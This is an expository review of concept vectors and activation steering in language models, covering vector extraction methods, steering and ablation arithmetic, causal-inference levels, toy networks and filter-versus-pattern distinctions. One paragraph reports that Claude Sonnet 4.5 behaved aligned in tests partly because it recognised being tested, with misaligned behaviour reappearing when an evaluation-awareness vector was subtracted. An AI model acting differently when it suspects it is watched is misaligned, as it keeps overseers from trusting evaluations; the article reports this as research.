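# Causal validity of concept vectors in neural networks: steering interventions and output saturation

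## Activations, concept vectors and how steering works

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing one long list of numbers after another. The list at one layer, for one image or piece of text, is an activation. A concept vector is a direction in the space of such lists that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as joy, truth or "group" in the mathematical sense. Researchers usually test a concept vector by steering, which means adding some amount of it to the activations while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. If adding a "joy" vector makes a language model write joyful text, that does not by itself show that the model uses the same direction when it writes joyful text unaided. One complication is saturation, where adding more of the vector hardly changes the output any further.

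In April 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a large example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The paper found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carried over from one context to another and influenced the model's outputs. Carrying over between contexts is fairly weak evidence, because *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced that kind of result with averaged static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, with no language model processing the text. Nobody can steer a table of word vectors, so the steering results are among the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

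### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given a prompt such as "The concert last night was", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. Each token has its own residual stream, a running vector that starts as the embedding and to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

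Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the stream at "was" can pick up something about "concert". The feed-forward network then works on each token's stream separately. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the layer as two additions:

h′ = h + ATTN(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + FFN(LN(h′))

LN stands for normalisation, which rescales a list to a standard size before the attention or feed-forward part receives it. One common version divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. The activation (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13), and so does (30, 40). Normalisation changes only the copy that goes into the next component, so the stream keeps its length.

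Everything enters the stream by addition, so a researcher who adds a vector halfway through the network is doing the same arithmetic as a layer. The added vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The individual entries of an activation vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same behaviour. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in single entries.

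After the last layer the model normalises the stream at "was" once more and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits y into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Suppose the only candidate tokens are "loud", "great" and "blue", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log-odds of "loud" over "great", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are 2 − 1 = 1 because the shared denominator cancels. Output saturation arises because probabilities cannot exceed 1, while logits have no upper limit. After computing the probabilities, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

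### Where concept vectors come from

Researchers obtain concept vectors in four main ways. A made-up example in which each activation has only two numbers shows how some of them differ. Suppose two joyful texts produce the activations (5, 3) and (3, 5), and two neutral texts produce (1, 1) and (1, −1).

**Difference of means.** The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another:

v = mean of h over texts with the concept − mean of h over texts without it

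Here that is (4, 4) − (1, 0) = (3, 4). Methods differ only in the choice of texts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another, using a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a large set of multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters, which is meant to cancel out everything the paired prompts have in common. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a model write 500 texts that exhibit the concept and compared them with either 500 texts of the opposite kind or 500 arbitrary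 ones. If the concept is joy, a comparison with texts about misery gives a different vector from a comparison with arbitrary texts, although both vectors may be labelled "joy".

**Linear probe.** A probe is a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether the concept is present:

P(concept | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here w · h is the dot product, the sum of the pairwise products of the entries of w and h. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)] averaged over examples, where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. The weight vector w then serves as the concept vector. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, which is how Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) defined their vectors for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with photographs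 of striped things in one group and random photographs in the other. A random collection of pictures also yields a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose results were not consistent.

In the two-number example, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between joyful and neutral texts is perpendicular to (1, 1), not to (3, 4). So the same four texts give two different vectors for joy, depending on the method.

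**Sparse autoencoder.** An autoencoder of this kind needs no labelled examples. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features fᵢ are zero for any given h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises every active feature. The concept vector is the decoder direction dᵢ, not the encoder weights eᵢ that detect the feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found that fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

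People or other models name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. The decomposition is incomplete, however. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave up to 35% unexplained.

**Gradient descent on the output.** Here researchers freeze the model and search for the vector that makes it produce the texts they want. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for such methods, give the objective as maximising

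Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₍before t₎, x; with h ← h + w)

over w, where x is a prompt and y a response that shows the concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that vectors trained this way steer better than differences of means and do less damage to the text. The record is mixed. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues the plain version finished last of all the steering methods, while a variant that also trains the vector to detect the concept came well ahead of difference of means.

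Averaging, probes and autoencoders all derive concept vectors from activations, and none of these methods requires the vector to affect the output. It is therefore a real discovery when adding such a vector changes what the model writes. Gradient-trained vectors are optimised to change the output, so successful steering alone is much less surprising.

### Adding a vector and taking one away

With a vector v in hand, steering is one line of arithmetic:

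h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. If the activation is h = (2, 1) and the difference-of-means vector is v = (3, 4), steering with α = 1 changes the activation to (5, 5). Many researchers first rescale v to length one, which gives (0.6, 0.8), so α = 1 changes the activation only to (2.6, 1.8). Strengths from different papers therefore cannot be compared without knowing the length of v. Turner and colleagues typically used coefficients below 15, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues raised α to 200. Wu and colleagues gave most of their vectors length one and set α to a factor times the largest activation observed for the concept. For each concept, they tried 14 factors, chose the best on half of their test instructions and scored it on the other half.

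Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer, usually by trying them all. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, Turner and colleagues found that a "weddings" vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and weakened at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. For Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

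The remaining choice is which token positions to add the vector to. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it throughout the prompt.

Steering can have large effects, but not always in the expected direction. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer showing a given behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people modify the model, this probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector once and 0.45 after subtracting it. For sycophancy, it was 0.63 without steering and slightly lower after either adding or subtracting the sycophancy vector. Larger multipliers made the model's free text visibly worse, so the researchers limited the range they used.

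Autoencoder features can also be steered by clamping. Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a fixed value k regardless of its previous value, which amounts to h ← h + (k − fᵢ(h))dᵢ when dᵢ has length one. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Unlike plain addition, clamping accounts for how much of the feature is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes adding a fixed vector as having a major limitation, because the same α can leave the model in quite different states depending on the prompt.

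Ablation goes the other way and removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside addition, to suppress refusals where addition induces them. With v rescaled to length one,

h ← h − (h · v)v

For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. This doesn't require choosing a strength, but activations from ordinary text don't necessarily have a dot product of zero with v. The neutral texts in the example averaged (1, 0), whose dot product with v is 0.6, so ablation would take a joyful activation below the neutral level.

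### History

Arithmetic on concept directions predates today's language models. Word vectors gave the well-known sum "king − man + woman = queen", and by 2016 researchers working on image generators could shift activations along a direction that corresponded to smiles. Kim and colleagues applied concept activation vectors to image classifiers in work posted in 2017 and published in 2018. They computed a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit for "zebra" changes as the activation starts to move towards "striped", rather than shifting the activation by a finite amount. They then reported the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative was positive. Gradient-trained steering vectors for language models followed in 2022, and activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, in 2023. Contrastive steering with many pairs appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and was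 published in 2024. Templeton and colleagues also steered a commercial model with autoencoder features in 2024.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work rests on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguished two claims within this idea. "Composition as addition" means that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, so the activation for informal feedback is the "feedback" vector plus the "informal" vector. "Intensity as scaling" means that more of a concept, or more confidence that it is present, corresponds to a longer vector in the same direction. Neither claim requires every concept to have just one direction. For instance, the days of the week might lie on a ring, as long as each point on the ring can be scaled and added this way.

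If the hypothesis held exactly, steering would be easy to interpret. Suppose the vector (0.6, 0.8) represents joy and (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it, represents formality. Then the activation (2, 1) is two units of joy plus one of formality. Adding one unit of joy gives three units of joy and one of formality, and ablating joy leaves one unit of formality.

Even if the hypothesis is true, real networks are probably less tidy, because they seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Templeton and colleagues start from this assumption, known as superposition, under which the directions are only nearly perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, if a third concept lay along (1, 0), every unit of joy would add 0.6 to its reading, though having only two dimensions exaggerates the problem. Hewitt also trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks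 at four different strengths, which is direct evidence against linearity.

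## What it means to call a concept vector causal

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the standard inference from steering: if intervening along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences the behaviour. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that process both pictures and text. After the researchers added a "blue" vector and subtracted a "red" one, the model Qwen described a red rose as blue. They used tests like this to check that their vectors were functionally relevant and not just correlated with colour.

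The inference is reasonable as far as it goes, but the word "causal" can cover at least five different claims. For a vector v and the concept of joy, they are:

- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the activation's component along v whether a text is joyful.
- Control: adding v makes the model write more joyfully.
- Necessity: removing v stops the model from writing joyfully where it otherwise would.
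- Use: when the model writes joyfully with nobody interfering, it does so partly because of the value of its activation along v.
- Uniqueness: v is the only direction of which this is true.

The rose example is evidence of control, but the other claims don't follow from it. Adding a vector can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, just as a fire on the floor can warm a room whose heating system doesn't run on fire. Necessity doesn't guarantee use either, because removing a direction may stop joyful writing by damaging the model's ability to write. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable representation may be epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations without affecting the output. Causal validity depends mostly on whether the model uses the direction, which is also the hardest of these claims to test directly.

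### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The first level, association, concerns what we can infer about Y from seeing X, written P(y | x). For example, a shop can use its sales records to check whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second, intervention, concerns what happens to Y if someone sets X to a value, written P(y | do(x)). The shop can't predict the effect of doubling a product's price from past sales alone, because the market may have been different when the price was last that high.

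A counterfactual question is about what Y would have been, in a case that has already happened, if X had been different. The corresponding probability is written P(y_x | x′, y′), where x′ and y′ are what actually occurred. An example is whether aspirin stopped a particular headache. A drug trial doesn't settle that, since nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin from the same patient. In Pearl's scheme, information from one level can be used to answer questions at that level and below, but not above it.

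*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to language models. Suppose a model's activations h predict whether it will refuse a request (y), so that p(y | h) differs from p(y). This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer. Replacing h with another value h̃ is an intervention, and the resulting distribution is p(y | do(h := h̃)). If the refusal rate changes, researchers have shown that changes at this layer affect refusal on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. An example of a counterfactual question is what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a user had tricked it into complying.

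In this scheme, decodability falls under association and control falls under intervention. Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the counterfactual level because it concerns what would have happened on a given input without the component. They argue that ordinary activation edits cannot establish necessity without a structural model, which specifies how the variables depend on one another and what to hold fixed.

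That seems too strict for the activations themselves. Unlike a patient with a headache, a neural network can process the same prompt twice, and with random sampling switched off, every step from input to output is a known equation. A researcher who reruns the prompt with one activation changed learns what the original run would have produced with that change. The counterfactual about the concept is harder. Asking what the model would have written had it not represented a request as harmful doesn't specify any activation values until someone has settled which ones count as not representing harm, which is itself in dispute.

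Joshi and colleagues take three terms from causal inference that help make such claims precise. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we knew it exactly. For a steering experiment, it might be the average change in the log-odds of a joyful continuation, over a set of prompts, when α goes from 0 to 1. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim is about, such as adding αv at layer 13 to every token after the prompt. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't reveal which, but a magnet does.

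Evidence identifies an answer when every hypothesis consistent with the evidence implies that answer. Suppose an experiment shows that adding v makes a model's text joyful. Several hypotheses could still be true. The model may have a joy variable along v, v may combine joy with a tendency to use exclamation marks, or v may trigger a mechanism that is never active in ordinary joyful text. All three imply that adding v produces joyful text, so the experiment identifies v as a way to control the output. Because they have different implications about whether the model normally uses v, the experiment doesn't settle that question.

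### A control handle or a causal variable

Joshi and colleagues use steering as one of their case studies. Suppose a vector v reliably shifts a model towards refusal or politeness. Then p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α, which makes v what they call a control handle. Researchers often go further and report that the model represents honesty or has a refusal variable. They are then claiming that v corresponds to a causal variable, which is something inside the model that its own computation passes through to produce the output.

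The vector might instead combine several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut the model doesn't ordinarily take. Joshi and colleagues therefore want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of text and is specific to a limited part of the activation space. Ideally, interventions on the vector would also combine with the model's other computations as the concept should.

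Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of papers implies stronger evidence than their methods provide. Language models graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, both for the level of evidence that the method provides and for the level that the wording implies. The wording implied a higher level in 53.5% of the claims that received a valid score, usually by one level. This figure depends on how one reads ordinary phrases, since the scheme counts "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims. If claims that rest only on conventional phrasing don't count, it falls to 47%. The seven grading models also agreed only moderately on the level of the wording, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The results are better evidence of loose vocabulary than of wrong findings, and they present them that way.

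Many users of steering could reasonably reply that they only need a way to control the model's behavior. If a company wants its chatbot to stop being rude, and subtracting a vector works in every kind of conversation it tests, it has little reason to care whether the model contains a rudeness variable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), written for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends a broader version of this view. It proposes choosing measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal and judging methods by their success on those tasks.

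The motivating example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of evaluation, the rate rose to about 8%.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a stand-in task is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the task and fail elsewhere. The Sonnet example partly supports this. The 8% was interesting as a sign of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. For it to serve that purpose, subtracting the vector must remove only the suspicion. If the subtraction also made the model less scrupulous in general, part of the 8% would be an artefact of steering. A control handle is therefore enough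 for someone who wants the effect itself and can test it in the conditions where it will matter, but not for someone who studies the steered model to learn about the unsteered one.

### Three small networks

Networks with one or two hidden units are enough to show that control, necessity and use are different properties. In each example below, the input x is the amount of joy in a text, and y measures how joyful the output is.

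In a simple example, a network outputs y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = x and h₂ is 0 for every natural input. A text with x = 3 gives h = (3, 0) and y = 3. Adding 2 to either h₁ or h₂ raises y to 5, so the output doesn't show which of the two the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like h₂ dormant, because swapping in its value from another natural input changes nothing, but some other value would change the output.

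Whether a researcher would find a vector that includes h₂ depends on the method. Difference of means gives a vector along h₁ alone, because joyful and neutral texts don't differ in h₂. Gradient descent on the output can also include h₂, because y rises equally fast with either number. Among vectors of length one, (0.71, 0.71) raises y the most, by 1.41 compared with 1 for h₁ alone, and half of that increase comes from h₂, which the network never uses.

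One precaution is to set the activation along v to the value it has on some other text, instead of adding an arbitrary amount. This is a form of activation patching. Makelov and colleagues construct a network with three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant, so only h₃ passes the signal on. Patching exposes h₂ as dormant in this network, because h₂ is 0 on the other text too, but the precaution doesn't always work.

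Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from a text with x = 5 into a text with x = 1 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the text with x = 5. The direction tracks the concept through the first number in h, which has no effect on the output, but changes the output through the second number, which is the same for every text. Makelov and colleagues add that these roles depend on the choice of coordinates in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer can turn the illusory direction into the genuine one. They consider this less of a problem in real models, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

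The second network is y = max(h₁, h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = x. A text with x = 3 gives (3, 3) and y = 3. Setting either h₁ or h₂ to 0 leaves y at 3, and y falls only if both are set to 0. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses such cases as overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. A related problem is preemption, for instance when a backup component takes over only after the usual one is removed. A researcher who removes one candidate at a time would wrongly conclude that neither h₁ nor h₂ is a cause. Steering h₁ has asymmetric effects, since adding 2 raises y to 5 while subtracting 2 leaves it at 3. Difference of means works here because it produces a vector along (1, 1), and ablating that vector removes both copies at once. It could not remove both if the second copy were in another layer.

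Finally, take y = sigmoid(h₁) with h₁ = x, so that y stays between 0 and 1. At h₁ = 6, y is 0.9975, and adding 2 to h₁ raises y by only 0.002. The same addition at h₁ = 0 raises y from 0.5 to 0.88. Steering a strongly joyful text therefore suggests that h₁ hardly matters, even though y depends only on h₁. Setting h₁ to 0 reveals the dependence by lowering y from 0.9975 to 0.5.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) described networks whose output depends crucially on an input even though the gradient is close to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a numerical example that corresponds to the function 1 − exp(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Any method that uses only this slope would therefore rate the input as nearly irrelevant.

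The directions in these networks compare with the five claims as follows:

| Network and direction | Decodability | Control | Necessity | Use | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = h₁ + h₂, testing h₂ | no | yes | no | no | no |
| y = max(h₁, h₂), testing h₁ | yes | upwards only | no | yes, alongside h₂ | no |
| y = sigmoid(h₁), testing h₁ at 6 | yes | barely visible | yes | yes | yes |

The strength of a steering effect therefore does not show whether the network uses a direction, since steering along a direction it never uses can have a stronger effect than steering along the only one it does use.

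### The argument from steering to representation

Someone who wants to get from a steering result to a claim about the model's own representation needs an argument along these lines:

1. Adding v makes the concept appear in the output.
2. The direction of v makes it appear, and not the mere size of the disturbance.
3. The measured change in the output reflects the size of the effect.
4. Later layers treat the steered activation as they would treat a natural one.
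5. No unrelated direction does the same.

Conclusion: the model represents the concept along v and uses it.

The conclusion is about use. Even if every premise holds, necessity could still fail because of a backup.

Whether the concept appears in the output depends on what the measurement counts as the concept. An automatic judge might give a "joy" vector a high score even if the vector only adds exclamation marks. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studies a vector meant to make a model less sycophantic, and notes that a tendency to oppose the user could produce the same change in behaviour. A model that disagrees with everyone would score well on questions where the user is wrong.

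The vector's size matters because almost any sufficiently long vector will change what a model writes. If a damaged model also shows the behaviour being studied, such as giving shorter answers, the disturbance alone could explain the result. Researchers therefore often compare v with random vectors of the same length. Luo and colleagues argue that vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. They instead adjust each vector until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount on unrelated prompts.

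Without the premise about measurement, neither a small nor a large measured change would mean much. In the sigmoid network, a direction the network uses can produce almost no measured change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that a very large change can also be misleading, using a comparison that involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz copy the whole activation from one run into another, which transfers only what the network computed at that point.

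A larger effect is not necessarily stronger evidence that a vector isolates a concept. On a film-review task in a small Qwen model, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied activations at the last step before the output. Copying only the part along one learned direction changed the log-odds three times as much as copying the entire activation. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned direction contributes 3, the rest must contribute −2, and copying only the learned direction leaves out that opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the network's own effect instead of to produce a larger one.

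The premise about natural activations is probably the most important. If an ordinary input could have produced the steered activation, then the later layers' response to it is part of their normal behavior, and control is good evidence of use. Otherwise, the experiment shows how those layers respond to an activation they never encounter, as with h₂ in the sum network. Adding a vector can easily produce such an activation. For example, if the days of the week lie on a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there may be no natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts this linear steering with a method that follows the curved surface on which the activations lie.

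Another concern is that steering can change a model's activations by much more than they naturally vary. In the two settings examined by Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the same two conditions. They also propose a demanding test of whether an edit has changed the internal state that later layers compute from. Suppose a model keeps track of a position through a series of moves, and a researcher changes its internal record of the position. If later layers use the new position, the model should apply the next move to it, so changing that move should change the result predictably. A vector that only pushes the model towards one answer would fail this test.

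The premise about unrelated directions is necessary because the label on v would otherwise be arbitrary. If vectors for politeness, the French language and joy all made a model equally cheerful, there would be no reason to call one of them the joy direction. Deciding which directions count as unrelated is difficult. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, gives a rough measure. Luo and colleagues found that the cosines between their vector and random directions had a standard deviation of 0.014, so a comparison with random directions covers only directions almost perpendicular to v.

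Another test used 320 control vectors built from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, with the sign of each pair flipped at random. Four of these controls had a larger effect than the real vector, but all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it, so they were hardly unrelated to it. Comparing v with vectors for neighbouring concepts is more informative, because it can show whether v represents joy in particular or something broader, such as enthusiasm.

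## Reading a concept and making the model express it

A vector that detects a concept perfectly can still work poorly for steering. Neuroscientists ran into this problem early, because they often train a classifier on brain recordings and then want to know where in the brain the signal comes from. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) start with an example of two measurement channels, one that picks up the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and one that picks up only the disturbance.

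### Filters and patterns

The same arithmetic applies to a network's activations. Let s be how joyful a text is and n how informal it is, and suppose the activation h has two entries:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The probe w = (1, −1) reads joy exactly, because w · h = (s + n) − n = s. It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ contains no information about joy. The weight on x₂ only cancels the informality in x₁.

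Steering with the probe means adding (1, −1) to the activation, which becomes (s + n + 1, n − 1). Informality, the second entry, falls from n to n − 1, while joy, the first entry minus the second, rises from s to s + 2. Adding (1, 0) instead gives (s + n + 1, n), which raises joy by 1 and leaves informality unchanged.

Haufe and colleagues call a vector like (1, −1) a filter, because it extracts the signal from the data, and (1, 0) an activation pattern, because it describes how the data change when the signal changes. In another of their examples, the average of x₂ is the same in both experimental conditions, yet the best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the classifier's combination of the two. Someone who used the weights to locate the signal would wrongly conclude that it was mainly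 in x₂.

A filter can be converted into a pattern if we know how the entries of the activation vary together. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the conversion to find which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder. For a single filter it comes to

a = Σw / (w · Σw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If joy and informality vary independently, this formula turns (1, −1) into (1, 0).

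Difference of means can give the pattern directly. Write Δs and Δn for the differences in average joy and average informality between the joyful texts and the neutral ones. Then

v = Δs (1, 0) + Δn (1, 1)

If the two groups are equally informal, Δn is zero and v points along (1, 0), however much informality varies within each group. But if the joyful texts are 1 unit more joyful and half a unit more informal, v is (1.5, 0.5), and steering with it also makes the model more informal. The conversion formula gives the same vector, so it doesn't fix this. The probe (1, −1) still reads joy exactly, so a correlated concept can distort the pattern without affecting the filter.

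*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept vectors. The researchers simulated activations by combining a concept signal with a random distractor. As they rotated the distractor, the classifier weights turned away from the true concept direction, while the pattern still recovered it. The paper counts signals from other concepts as distractors. In real text, these signals often occur with the concept rather than at random. For example, joyful texts may also mention more parties and contain more exclamation marks. How well difference of means works therefore depends on how closely the two sets of texts match apart from the concept.

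Two comparisons in language models, both cited by Gangloff (2026) in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, fit this account. Li and colleagues (2023) found that a difference of means steered models toward truthfulness better than the weights of the best probe did. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that difference-of-means directions for truth had larger causal effects than logistic-regression probes of similar accuracy. Both results would be expected if probe weights partly serve to cancel other signals, though neither proves that this is the reason.

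### Detectors and levers in practice

AXBENCH, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, scored methods on both detecting concepts and steering with them. Difference of means was among the best detectors, but it steered worse than prompting or fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. Prompting isn't a direction in activation space, so its success doesn't tell us whether a better steering direction exists. But vectors trained for both tasks also steered better than difference of means, which suggests that averaging leaves out something that matters for the output.

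Sparse autoencoders use separate weights for reading a concept (the encoder) and for writing it (the decoder). Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name is a poor guide to the effect of adding the feature's decoder direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, therefore gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well a feature captures patterns in the text the model reads, and the output score measures whether it has an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores made autoencoder steering two to three times as effective, close to supervised methods. Autoencoders' poor results in AXBENCH may therefore be partly due to how researchers chose the features.

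In single neurons, too, what activates the neuron can differ from what it outputs. A neuron in the feed-forward network has input weights that determine when it activates, and one fixed output vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

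A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons by both what makes them fire and what they add to the output. Steering with their output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons usually detected concepts less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An output vector is better evidence about the model in one respect, because the network itself adds that vector when it processes ordinary text. But a steering experiment can add far more of it than the neuron ever does.

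A model that represents a concept need not express it when someone adds more of the concept, though the discussion so far has assumed that it should. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish the concepts a model relies on from those it expresses. For example, to refuse a harmful request, a model must rely on recognising the harm without producing harmful text. Adding a genuine "harmful request" vector should therefore make the model refuse more often. If the model wrote harmful text instead, that would be a reason to doubt the vector's label. Whether a steering result counts as a success depends on what the model normally does with the concept.

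### Concept vectors in mathematics

Gangloff tested how much reading a concept differs from making the model express it in mathematics, where definitions determine how concepts relate. The study assembled 201 concepts, including structures such as groups and metric spaces, techniques such as induction, and objects such as the integers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. Each concept vector is the average activation at the last token of that concept's texts, minus the average over all concepts. Two reasoning models based on Qwen, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, supplied the activations for the steering experiments. These experiments used subsets of the concepts, such as 53 for steering on unrelated prompts.

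Gangloff calls the concept vector the reading vector, although in the terms of Haufe and colleagues it is an estimate of a pattern. The writing vector is the direction that most raises the logit of the concept's name. To compute it, Gangloff used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. If a small vector δ is added at some layer, the final activation changes by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of partial derivatives. J differs from text to text, so the lens averages it over many ordinary texts, in this case BBC news articles. The writing vector for a token then points along

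u = Jᵀ(g ⊙ W)

where W is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, g contains the learned weights of the final normalisation, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is a first-order estimate, which means it describes the effect of small additions.

For comparison, Gangloff built vectors for 48 emotions with the same text generator. The table gives the main results. The identification rate is how often a concept vector is closer to the writing vector of its own name than to those of 11 other names from the same group, where chance is about 8%. The last two rows give the median rank of the concept's name among all tokens, ordered by how much adding the concept vector raises their log-probability.

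| Measure | Emotions | Mathematical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine with writing vector, 7B | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Typical cosine with writing vector, 32B | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Identification rate, single-token names, 7B | 75% | 36% |
| Identification rate, single-token names, 32B | 78% | 28% |
| Rank of the name, 7B | 46–60 | 1,500–3,800 |
| Rank of the name, 32B | 20–40 | 16,000–29,000 |

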